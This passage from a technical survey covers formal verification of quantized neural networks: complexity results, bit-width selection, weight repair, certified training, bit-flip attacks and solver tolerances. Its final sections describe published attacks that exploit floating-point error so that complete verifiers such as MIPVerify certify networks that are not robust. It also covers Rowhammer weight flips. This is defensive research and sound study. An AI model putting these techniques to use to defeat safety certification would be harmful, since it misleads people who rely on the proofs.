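The paper illustrates this with a single input *x*, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The difference between the networks lies between 0.09*x* − 0.45 and 0.03*x* + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within the tolerance for at least 13.9% of values of *x*, and Bernstein's guarantees 23.6%. A direct calculation guarantees 77.8%, because the upper expression never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when *x* is less than about −0.56, which happens for 22.2% of values. The inequalities are useful when there are hundreds of inputs and the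 exact calculation becomes difficult, but their guarantees can be much weaker.

For an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, Li and colleagues removed between 1% and 15% of the network by pruning. They then computed how far 30 randomly chosen pixels could vary, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the guarantee failed:

| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | All inputs | 99.99%, Hoeffding | 99.99%, Bernstein |
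|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Giving up the guarantee for one input in 10,000 increased the permitted change by 9% to 20%. Like counts of failing inputs, such a guarantee is better suited to random sensor noise than to attackers, who can look for the exceptions. The calculation also assumes that pixels vary independently, which they don't in real images.

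SimCert gives both networks ordinary real-valued ReLUs, so it is not bit-precise for either one. It represents compression as a change to the weights or as neurons fixed at zero. Its certificates therefore cover the effect of rounding the weights but not the rounding and clamping between layers. Covering those too would require linear bounds that include them, such as QEBVerif's. Li and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

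## How hard the problem is in theory

Exact verifiers for quantized networks handle much smaller networks than the best verifiers for real-valued ones. In 2021 Henzinger and colleagues asked whether this was because the tools were worse or because the problem was harder. They proved a theorem that seemed to show the problem was harder, but later work shows that the theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary 8-bit network.

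### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory the worst cases need as the description of the problem gets longer. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it may grow exponentially. ("Short", "quickly" and "moderate" all mean at most some fixed power of the length of the description.)

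Each class contains the one before it. NP and NEXPTIME are known to differ. Most researchers expect that NP and PSPACE also differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is *hard* for a class if one can quickly translate every problem in the class into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

In verification, the yes-or-no question is whether a counterexample exists. Membership in NP guarantees a short certificate for every "yes" answer, but not a short proof that no counterexample exists.

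### Real-valued networks

For a real-valued ReLU network with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can guess which neurons are active. Each ReLU then either passes its input on or outputs 0, so the network becomes a linear function. The conditions, together with inequalities that force each neuron to behave as guessed, form a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. For a digit classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the guess is 96 bits long.

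To show that the problem is NP-hard, one builds Boolean formulas out of ReLUs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Alsmann and colleagues describe these gadgets:

| Formula | Network |
|---|---|
| not a | ReLU(1 − a) |
| a or b or c | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s = a + b + c |
| all of C₁, …, Cₙ | ReLU(C₁ + … + Cₙ − (n − 1)) |

For example, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)" is true when exactly one of its two variables is true. For a = 1 and b = 0, both brackets give 1, so the network outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. For a = b = 1, the second bracket gives 0, so the network outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The network can therefore output 1 if and only if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem for formulas in general.

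The construction needs one more gadget to rule out fractional inputs. The formula "(a or a) and (not a or not a)" is a contradiction, but a = 1/2 makes both brackets equal to 1. The network therefore also computes 1/2 − |a − 1/2| for every variable, and the output condition requires this to be 0. Among inputs between 0 and 1, only 0 and 1 meet this condition.

Quantization doesn't remove this hardness. The gadgets use only the constants 0, 1 and 1/2, which almost any number format stores exactly. Summing *n* brackets at once takes about log₂ *n* bits, but combining them in pairs keeps every sum to at most 2, so even networks with very few bits can express any formula.

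### The PSPACE-hardness proof

Henzinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether a quantized network's outputs can satisfy a bit-level condition is PSPACE-hard, even if the inputs are unrestricted. Without the network, deciding whether such a condition can be true is NP-complete. The conditions they considered combine the outputs bit by bit, using AND, OR, NOT and tests for equality. These also cover linear inequalities, because an extra output neuron can compute the sum in the inequality and shift away everything except its sign bit.

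The proof translates Boolean formulas in which each variable comes with "for every" or "there is". Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. The translation relies on storing a whole truth table in one number.

For example, the formula "for every a there is a b that differs from it" can be encoded with two-digit strings. The first digit is a variable's value when a = 0 and the second is its value when a = 1, so a is 01. The value of b may depend on a, so b also needs two digits, which the network takes as input. XOR gives 1 wherever two strings differ, so if b is 10, the result is 11. This means b differs from a in both cases and the formula is true. The output condition only has to check that the result is all ones.

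Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a b that differs from every a". Now b may not depend on a, so the network copies the first digit of the input into the second place, which leaves only 00 and 11. The XOR is then 01 or 10, so the formula is false.

With *k* "for every" variables, each string needs 2ᵏ digits. Such strings are too long to write out in the condition, so the network has to build them. For two variables, the string for the first is 0101. The network starts with 1111, shifts it right by one place and by two places to get 0111 and 0011, and subtracts the second from the first to get 0100. It then adds a copy of 0100 shifted right by two places, which gives 0101. For longer strings, each further step doubles the part that is filled in. The initial string of ones is another input, and the output condition checks that its first digit is 1 and that every 1 is followed by another.

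This construction keeps the description short only if the bit width of the numbers is written in binary or decimal. A formula with 100 variables, 50 of them bound by "for every", needs at most 10,504 neurons, and the width, 2⁵⁰ bits, can be written in 16 decimal digits. But each neuron holds a number that would fill about 141 terabytes.

Henzinger and colleagues took the theorem as evidence that inefficient methods were not the only cause of the gap between the tools. They noted, however, that bit-level conditions can express more than verification usually needs. They left the problem's exact complexity open, giving NEXPTIME as an easy upper bound.

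### What the theorem depends on

Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, pointed out that the proof relies on writing the width in binary. They presumed that the problem would be in NP if the width were written in unary, so that a width of 8 takes eight marks. In May 2026 Alsmann and colleagues worked out the different cases:

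| What the verifier receives | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Network with exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a separate fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights and a separate floating-point format, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
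| Exact weights and any separate floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The file for an already quantized network stores its weights in the format that the device uses. An 8-bit weight takes up 8 bits, so the numbers can't be exponentially longer than the description. One can therefore guess an input, run the network and check the conditions in polynomial time. This also holds for bit-level conditions, which are easy to check once the values are known.

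In the other rows, the network has exact weights and comes with a separate instruction such as "use numbers of this many bits". Alsmann and colleagues have in mind a trained network that someone imports to run on their own hardware. They attribute the jump to PSPACE to the richer conditions rather than to quantization, but in their table the problem reaches PSPACE only when the format is also given separately, with its width in binary.

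*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for state-space models, which process a text by updating a fixed-size memory after each word. It considers separately the cases where the bit width is constant, written in unary, or written in binary.

### What the membership proofs assume

The result for already quantized networks assumes only that the size of the problem includes every bit of the stored weights, while the proofs for separate formats assume more.

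With linear conditions and an exponentially large width, an arbitrary input is too long to guess. Alsmann and colleagues therefore use a theorem that any linear program with a solution also has one with a short description. But the theorem applies to exact arithmetic, and the device rounds. Suppose we want to know whether a network that computes x − 3 · (x/3) can have a positive output. In exact arithmetic the output is always 0, so the linear program has no solution. With two fractional bits, the weight 1/3 becomes 1/4, and an input of 1 gives an output of 1/4.

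The proof does not separately address such rounding effects. It also assumes that the weights can be quantized in polynomial time, but writing out 1/3 to exponentially many places takes longer than that. The result may well be true, but the proof seems incomplete for enormous bit-widths. This gap doesn't matter for realistic bit-widths, because one can guess the input.

The PSPACE result for bit-level conditions uses an automaton that reads the numbers one digit at a time, starting with the lowest, and stores only the carry between digits. To check that y = 3x, for example, it multiplies each digit of x by 3, adds the carry, compares the last digit of the result with the matching digit of y, and carries the rest. The carry never exceeds 2, however long x is. The automaton guesses at the start which neurons are active and how each sum rounds, and checks these guesses along the way. It has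 exponentially many states, but a short program can describe them, and polynomial memory is known to be enough to decide whether such an automaton accepts anything.

This assumes that a small carry is enough for every weight. A small carry is enough to multiply by 3, but multiplying by 1/3, stored to exponentially many places, involves all the earlier digits of the other number. Alsmann and colleagues don't explain how the automaton would handle that.

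Floating-point numbers cause a further difficulty. Before adding two of them, the device shifts the smaller one until the exponents match, and the automaton has to store all the digits in between. If the exponent has a constant width, the shift is bounded by a constant. This covers bfloat16 and single precision, which have exponents of the same width and differ only in the number of significant bits. If the exponent's width can also grow, the automaton may have to store exponentially many digits. The only known upper bound is then NEXPTIME, obtained by guessing the exponentially long input and running the network on it. It is not known whether the general case is harder than PSPACE.

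### Why the tools lag behind

For a fixed 8-bit network, verification is NP-complete both before and after quantization, so the 2021 theorem doesn't explain why tools for quantized networks lag behind. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that these tools need no asymptotic overhead compared with those for real-valued networks. That seems too optimistic as a forecast of running times, because two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time to solve at realistic sizes.

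A more likely cause is the shape of the functions involved. A ReLU has two straight pieces. After rounding and clamping to 8 bits, it becomes a staircase with 256 flat steps, and the number of steps doubles with every extra bit. Henzinger and colleagues give this as one reason methods based on linear programming become extremely inefficient for quantized networks.

Fixing 96 yes-or-no choices, one per neuron, reduces the verification of the real-valued digit classifier to a linear program. In the quantized version, fixing the same choices doesn't remove the rounding, so the remaining problem is an integer program, which is NP-hard in general. Fixing the rounding too would mean choosing one of 256 steps for every neuron, which takes 768 bits instead of 96, and the pixels would still have to be whole numbers.

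Rounding also weakens the linear relaxations that solvers use to rule out many cases at once. A linear program can exactly represent a real-valued neuron that is certain to be active, but a rounded neuron almost always adds up to half a rounding step of slack in either direction. If two neurons round the same value, their outputs are equal, but the relaxation, like interval arithmetic, allows them to differ by up to one step in either direction. With 100 such pairs, it allows a total error of 100 steps. The solver has to split the problem into cases to establish that the outputs are equal, which a real-valued verifier doesn't need to do.

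This slack matters less when the steps are small compared with the margin between the labels. That may be why EQV could use bounds from a real-valued verifier to settle most 8-bit cases with small input changes. Far more research has also gone into real-valued networks, which probably helped.

### Graph networks

A graph neural network processes nodes, such as the accounts in a social network, and the links between them. Each layer combines every node's numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. A property of such a network has to hold for every possible graph, which makes verification harder even if each number has only a few bits.

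Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a bot-detecting network that scores an account by dividing its number of messages per minute by 125. The property "every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute scores at least 0.6" holds, since such an account scores at least 0.8. If the required score is 0.9, their method finds a counterexample, an account with exactly 100 messages a minute and four neighbours with 250 each.

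Verifying quantized graph neural networks has been proved PSPACE-complete when the bit width is written in unary. The output at a node depends on a tree of neighbours that can grow exponentially with the number of layers. With 10 layers, the tree can reach nodes up to 10 links away, and if every node adds five neighbours, its outermost level has almost 10 million nodes. The verifier needs only polynomial memory because it explores the tree one branch at a time and discards each branch before starting the next. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for 3-bit numbers. If the number of layers is fixed and the limit on neighbours per node is written in unary, the whole tree is small enough to guess, and finding a counterexample is in NP.

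Many graph networks also have a global readout, which gives every node the sum over all nodes in the graph. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a counterexample for these networks is NEXPTIME-complete. The global sum lets a network count nodes, so one can be built to accept only graphs that contain a correctly coloured grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares. A verifier can no longer check such a graph one branch at a time. The proof assumes that sums saturate and that the network adds values in order of size, which real software may not do.

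If the graph is limited to at most N nodes, with N written in unary, finding a counterexample is NP-complete again. Even then, a prototype that Chernobrovkin and colleagues built with the software verifier ESBMC took dramatically longer on graphs with two nodes than on graphs with one.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, take texts of varying length. At each position in the text, a mechanism called attention scores the other positions and collects information from those with high scores. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies how hard it is to decide whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text. If the transformer accepts exactly the texts that violate a property, this is the same as deciding whether the property has a counterexample.

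With unlimited precision the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. With attention, a network can look up distant positions precisely enough to check whether a text describes a valid arrangement of tiles, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such an arrangement exists. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

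Fixed precision makes the problem decidable. With fixed-width numbers, attention can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so pieces of a very long text can be removed without changing the result. Sälzer and colleagues proved that if a transformer with periodically repeating position markers accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. This puts the problem in NEXPTIME for these transformers. They also proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary position markers. Their hardness proofs use attention restricted to the highest-scoring positions, and they don't know whether the results also hold for softmax, the smoother weighting that real models use.

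Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, found an even harder case. In their transformers, attention picks a single position and can be restricted to earlier or later ones. Such a transformer can count up to 2^(2ᴺ), a 309-digit number when N = 10, with a description whose size is polynomial in N. The shortest text it accepts can have roughly that many symbols. Deciding whether it accepts at least one text is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, which contains NEXPTIME. So is deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts, which one would want to know about a model and its quantized version. The restriction to earlier or later positions is probably why texts of exponential length no longer suffice.

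All of these results are for texts of any length. If the length is limited, the complexity again depends on how the limit is written. Sälzer and colleagues proved that, for any transformer that runs in polynomial time, the problem is in NEXPTIME if the limit is in binary and in NP if it is in unary. Verifying a model that reads at most 1,000 words is therefore the same kind of problem as verifying an 8-bit image classifier, because in both cases one can guess an input, run the model and check the output.

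## Choosing bit widths and training so that the proof succeeds

A verification run can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. If it doesn't produce a proof, a developer can change the bit widths, adjust some of the weights or retrain the network, each of which takes more work than the one before. Most methods for making these changes date from 2022 to 2024, so their running times reflect the solvers and hardware of those years.

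### False or merely undecided

The first step is to check whether the property is false. If a counterexample also violates the property on the device, the property is false and more solver time will not help. If the device's output for that input satisfies the property, the encoding does not match the device's arithmetic and needs correcting.

It also helps to run the counterexample on the original network. If the original clearly violates the property too, the developer has to change the weights, because a network quantized with enough bits will reproduce the violation. If the original handles the input correctly, a fine enough quantization will too, though the next width may not be enough and other inputs may still fail.

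A timeout is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails, and neither is an "unknown" from a verifier that uses loose bounds. Running the verifier longer often helps little, as Huang and colleagues found with their largest network. A developer can instead search for attacks, try to prove the property for a smaller region, or switch to a network that is easier to verify.

### Searching for widths with counterexamples

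Binary search can't reliably find the smallest safe width because a property can hold at one width and fail at a larger one. This happens in the chain of three neurons from Giacobbe and colleagues, where the property holds with 1 fractional bit and fails with 2. A search that tested 2 first would rule out all smaller widths, including 1. Worse, a search that found a proof for 1 would treat 2 as safe, so every width that might be used in a product needs its own proof.

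If each layer can have a different width, there are also far too many combinations to verify. Seven layers with 2 to 32 bits each allow about 27 billion. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, avoid verifying most of them by keeping a short list *H* of inputs and repeating two steps:

1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidates through random changes and recombination, looks for the smallest widths at which the quantized network agrees with the original on every input in *H*.
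2. A verifier checks whether the two networks agree everywhere in small regions around a few sample inputs. If they do, the search ends. If not, the verifier returns an input on which they disagree, and this input joins *H*.

The first step only has to run the network on a few inputs, so it can try many candidates. Each new counterexample rules out every combination of widths that fails on it, and the method never assumes that more bits are safer. In the extended version, Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues, in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), state the first step as

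$$\min_{n_1,\dots,n_L} \sum_h p_h\, n_h \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^q(x) \simeq f(x) \;\text{ for all } x \in H$$

Here $n_h$ is the number of bits for layer *h*, and $p_h$ is larger for layers with more neurons. The sign ≃ means that both networks give the same label or, for the ACAS Xu networks, scores within 0.05 of each other.

In the 2022 tests, every completed run succeeded with its first candidate, so the loop never used a counterexample. The harder 2023 tests covered 27 networks with three region sizes each. They used either the software verifier ESBMC or NNEquiv, a tool for comparing two networks, and limited each check to 20 minutes.

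| Outcome | ESBMC | NNEquiv |
|---|---|---|
| Widths found and proved | 17 | 33 |
| Timeout | 55 | 30 |
| No suitable widths found | 9 | 12 |
| Verifier crashed | 0 | 6 |

All 17 successes with ESBMC were on networks with at most 30 hidden neurons. For four of the nine ACAS Xu networks, the search proposed 2 bits for every layer in at least one run, because nothing in *H* ruled that out. The verifier then timed out on that proposal.

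The two verifiers also led to very different widths. For a flower classifier with two layers of four neurons, checked over the largest regions, the search ended at 12, 10 and 10 bits after 11 rounds with ESBMC, and at 4, 2 and 3 bits after three rounds with NNEquiv. If the smaller network agreed with the original throughout those regions, it would have passed all of ESBMC's counterexamples, and a perfect search would have chosen it in the ESBMC run too. So either the genetic algorithm missed it or the verifiers disagree. Matos and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to ESBMC finding counterexamples that NNEquiv does not, which would cast doubt on some of NNEquiv's proofs.

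Even a correct proof of equivalence covers very little when it applies only around the samples. The verifier proved one quantized wheat-seed classifier equivalent to the original in those regions, yet quantization had cut its accuracy from 90.5% to 69.0%. Networks quantized with GPFQ, a standard method, did worse on equivalence. Matos and colleagues checked 31 of them, and only 8 passed.

CEG4N quantizes only the weights and biases. The network converts them back to floating point before computing, so a proof does not cover an integer device that also rounds between layers.

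### Working backwards from the property

*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Quadapter, a tool that calculates how much error each layer can tolerate, rather than proposing widths and testing them. The tool starts with a property that the verifier DeepPoly can prove for the original network.

Suppose a hidden neuron computes *h* = 0.3*x* for *x* between 0 and 10, the output is 5 − *h*, and the property requires an output of at least 1. The property holds as long as *h* is at most 4. In the original network *h* never exceeds 3, so quantization can change it by up to 1 without violating the property. With 1 fractional bit, the weight 0.3 becomes 0.5 and *h* can be off by 2, which is too much. With 2, the weight becomes 0.25 and the error is at most 0.5, so Quadapter would choose 2 fractional bits.

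For a whole network, Quadapter first goes backwards from the output. At each layer it computes a region of values from which the remaining layers are certain to satisfy the property. If DeepPoly bounds a neuron by the expressions $f^{\le}$ and $f^{\ge}$, with a numerical range from *l* to *u*, the region has the form

$$f^{\le} - \chi\,\frac{u-l}{2} \;\le\; x \;\le\; f^{\ge} + \chi\,\frac{u-l}{2}$$

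A mixed-integer program finds the largest safe χ for the layer. In the example, (*u* − *l*)/2 is 1.5 and χ is 2/3, which gives the tolerance of 1. Quadapter then works forwards through the layers. For each one, it tries fractional widths from the smallest up and keeps the first that holds all the layer's possible values inside the region. It checks each width directly, so non-monotonic behaviour is not a problem.

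The next table gives the results for digit classifiers, with 250 properties each (50 images, each with five sizes of change, from 1 to 5 grey levels). The paper counts a weighted sum and its ReLU as two layers, so its layer counts are twice those shown here.

| Hidden layers | Solved | Average bits per layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 250 | 6, 3 | 97.8% | 95.6% |
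| 2 × 100 | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 97.6% | 94.1% |
| 3 × 100 | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| 2 × 512 | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 98.2% | 94.5% |

Early layers need more bits because the computed regions become more conservative with each step backwards. A relaxed version lets some hidden neurons, such as a quarter of them, leave their regions but still checks the output strictly, so it remains sound. It solved 208 properties for the three-layer network, with 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits. On clothing images, the strict version lost 9 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, and the relaxed version lost 1.5 to 6.

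Each of these solutions covers one image and one permitted change, but a product needs one set of widths for all its properties. Quadapter can search for shared widths, and does so to rule out hidden triggers, with a statistical guarantee over images. For 5-by-5-pixel triggers, it solved 44 of 50 cases on the smallest digit network and 26 of 50 on the one with two hidden layers.

Like CEG4N, Quadapter quantizes only the weights and biases. Its widths are a good starting point for an integer network, but the final build still needs a bit-precise check. *ARQ* (2024) is another attempt to combine mixed bit widths with certified robustness.

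### Repairing a few weights

If no acceptable widths work, a developer can keep the format and change individual weights. *QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a technique from software debugging to choose the weights. It runs the original and quantized networks on a set of images and records which neurons are on in one network but off in the other. A neuron is suspicious if its state differs between the networks often on images that they label differently and rarely on the rest.

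For each suspicious neuron, a solver looks for the smallest changes δ to its weights that restore the original's behaviour. If the neuron should be on for an input *x* but is off, the constraints are

$$\min M \quad \text{subject to} \quad -M \le \delta_i \le M, \qquad \sum_i (w_i + \delta_i)\,x_i > 0$$

If it should be off, the last inequality reverses. With weights 0.5 and −0.75 and both inputs equal to 1, the sum is −0.25, so each weight has to rise by slightly more than 0.125 to make the sum positive. The published constraints do not require the new weights to be values that the format can store, so rounding them again could undo the repair.

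| Network | Original | 8-bit weights | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.80% | 65.86% | 70.77% |
| VGGNet | 78.67% | 78.57% | 79.29% |
| ResNet-18 | 79.32% | 79.16% | 79.20% |
| Conv3 | 66.48% | 66.20% | 66.46% |
| Conv5 | 72.90% | 72.64% | 72.58% |

Only MobileNetV2 had lost much accuracy before repair, and repairing ten neurons recovered most of it. But repairing ten randomly chosen neurons worked almost as well, giving 70.75% accuracy, so the ranking contributed little in that case. The other gains are small, and the table overstates them because it shows the best of several settings. Repairs can also reduce accuracy, as when changing five output neurons of VGGNet lowered it to 69.04%.

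QNNRepair improves test accuracy but does not prove any property of the repaired network. A developer could add a verifier's counterexamples to the images used for repair, but would then have to verify the repaired network from scratch.

### Training for the proof

Retraining takes the most computation but has produced the largest gains. Sparse training made binarized networks much faster to verify. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) trains multi-bit networks so that simple interval bounds are enough for a proof.

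During training, their method passes a whole interval of permitted values through the network for each pixel. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu_j$ and half-widths $r_j$, its weighted sums have

$$\mu_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mu_j + b_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|\, r_j$$

The method then rounds and clamps both ends of each interval as the device would. This is sound because neither operation can reverse the order of two numbers. During training, the method treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1, as EQV does in its search for attacks.

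The result is a lower bound $\underline{y}$ and an upper bound $\overline{y}$ for every label's score. For an image with the correct label *j*, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{i \ne j} \max\big(\overline{y}_i - \underline{y}_j,\; 0\big)$$

If the correct label scores at least 5 and two other labels score at most 7 and 3, the loss is 2. When the correct label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, the loss is 0 and the bounds prove that the predicted label cannot change.

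Lechner and colleagues also turned these bounds into a complete verifier that runs on a graphics processor. If the bounds for a region don't prove robustness, the verifier searches the region for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the region in half along its widest input and repeats the process on each half. Because the inputs are integers, the splitting eventually ends at single images, for which the bounds are exact. In the worst case the verifier has to try every image, so it needs a time limit.

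The tests used 8-bit convolutional networks and allowed 20 seconds per image. The table compares the share of images labelled correctly under every permitted change with the results Henzinger and colleagues had obtained using bit-vectors for a smaller 6-bit network.

| Images | Largest change, grey levels | Bit-vectors | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Digits | 1 | 99% (subset of images) | 98.8% |
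| Digits | 4 | 53% | 95.6% |
| Clothing | none | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Clothing | 1 | 76% | 80.0% |
| Clothing | 4 | 36% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from training. Without splitting, the bounds and the attack search left 3.51% of digit images undecided at 4 grey levels, and splitting reduced this only to 3.47%. For clothing images, splitting reduced the share from 19.23% to 18.51%.

On CIFAR-10, the colour photographs, robustness came at a high price. The outcome depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small:

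| Weight decay | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, 1 grey level | Certified, 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Lechner and colleagues attribute the failure to clamping. The intervals grow until their ends reach the smallest and largest values the format can store. The clamp is flat there, so training no longer has a gradient to improve the bounds with. Larger networks had the same problem. The researchers suggested adapting each layer's range to the intervals instead of to the ordinary activations, but left this to future work.

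### Proofs that survive changed weights

All of these proofs assume that the stored weights don't change. A Rowhammer attack can change them by accessing some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. BFAVerifier (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a property holds for every network that an attacker could produce by flipping up to *n* bits in each of *m* parameters. By default *m* is 1, because reliably changing several chosen parameters is very difficult.

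In the paper's example, a weight of −1 is stored in four bits as 1111. Flipping one bit turns it into 7, −5, −3 or −2. For one input, the intact network's two scores are 0 and −0.14, so it chooses the first label. If the sign bit flips, the second score becomes 1 and the label changes.

Checking each possible network separately takes too long. An 8-bit network with 52,650 parameters has 421,200 versions with one flipped bit, and about 8.5 million if up to four bits of one parameter can flip. BFAVerifier replaces a parameter with an interval that contains all its possible values, and bounds the outputs for the whole interval at once. For the weight above, the interval from −5 to 7 also contains 0 to 6, which no single flip can produce. The tool can split such intervals to tighten the bounds. A mixed-integer program checks the parameters that remain unresolved, so the method is complete.

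Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 4 to 8 bits and up to four bit flips in one parameter. The interval method was up to 30 times faster than checking each altered network with DeepPoly, and proved a similar number of cases. They report that BFAVerifier could rule out successful attacks for most of the unattacked networks in their benchmark. These proofs, like those of CEG4N and Quadapter, do not account for integer rounding between layers.

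More bits give little protection against a flipped sign bit. In the paper's format, the largest weight or bias in a layer has the stored value $2^{Q-1}-1$ or its negative, where *Q* is the number of bits. A flipped sign bit changes any stored value in the layer by $2^{Q-1}$, which is 1.14 times the size of the largest at 4 bits and 1.01 times at 8 bits. Training that avoids a few unusually large parameters should therefore help more than a wider format.

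## Checking the verifier's answer

A developer can check whether a counterexample is real by running it on the device, but a claim of proof is harder to check. The developer can trust it only if the formula describes the device correctly, the solver has no bugs, and the solver's own rounding errors don't change the result.

The rules of the annual verification competition account for this difference. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions accepted inputs that missed the conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, only an exact violation can overturn another tool's proof. A tool still gets its points if the input meets its conditions exactly and the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴. Integer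 networks don't need this allowance, because every correct implementation produces the same whole numbers.

False alarms may also be much more common than false proofs. On the C programs of Manino and colleagues, the eight software verifiers gave 225 wrong answers when run without extra code for mathematical functions. Of these, 215 were false alarms, and the other 10 were false proofs from one tool, PeSCo.

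### Tolerances in integer programs

Gurobi, the solver behind the integer-programming verifiers, accepts solutions that slightly violate constraints. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default tolerances as 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for an integer variable's distance from a whole number.

Large constants magnify these errors. The encoding of a ReLU contains the constraint *z* ≤ M*b*, in which *b* = 0 should force the output *z* to be 0. Suppose a developer sets M to 10⁷ to be on the safe side. If *b* is 10⁻⁶, the solver still accepts it as 0, and the constraint becomes

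$$z \le 10^7 \times 10^{-6} = 10$$

In the solver's model, a neuron that is off can now output any value up to 10. At the full integer tolerance of 10⁻⁵, it could output 100. If interval bounds justify M = 8, the output is at most 0.00008, so the only possible whole number is 0.

Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable and the search faster. Gurobi also lets users tighten the integer tolerance, but warns that this often slows the solver significantly and has limited success. It recommends the IntegralityFocus setting instead, which makes the solver work harder to avoid solutions that rely on the tolerance. Neither setting fully solves near-ties in requantization.

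Slack of this kind allows behaviour that the device doesn't have, so by itself it leads to false counterexamples. A false proof requires the solver to discard a real solution. Gurobi's manual shows how this can happen, using a linear program with a known optimal solution. Randomly changing the units of the variables makes no difference mathematically, but with factors of up to 10⁸, the solver stops almost immediately and reports that the problem is infeasible or unbounded. A verification query whose variables all have finite bounds can't be unbounded, so the same report would amount to a claim that no counterexample exists.

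### Networks that fooled complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes real-valued ReLU networks for Gurobi. They trained one small network on digits and one on colour photographs. For each network, they chose 32 test images on which MIPVerify had proved it robust, and darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. Then they used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of around 10⁻⁷ per pixel until the label changed.

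They ran the attack against five routines that PyTorch can use for convolutions. The table shows how many of the proofs they refuted.

| Routine | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

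In total, Jia and Rinard succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd routine, which is faster but less accurate than the others, was the most vulnerable. The attack looks for images on the edge of robustness, so these numbers are not error rates for ordinary use. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) notes that the refuted proofs were for artificially altered images, and presents an attack that works on unaltered test images.

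The looser bounds of CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gave some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. However, when Jia and Rinard designed a network to fool CROWN, they refuted its proof on all five routines.

Some of these failures may be due only to rounding in the deployed network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks for which MIPVerify gives the wrong answer even about exact arithmetic. The crucial neuron computes

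$$C = \text{ReLU}(\omega B - \omega + 1), \qquad \omega \ge 2^{54}$$

If *B* = 1, the exact result is 1, as is the result on a device that adds the bias last. But in double precision, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴, so a solver that starts by adding the 1 to a large term gets 0 and wrongly reports that the neuron never switches on. Zombori and colleagues ran MIPVerify with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), trying 8,500 combinations of settings per solver, and it gave the wrong answer every time.

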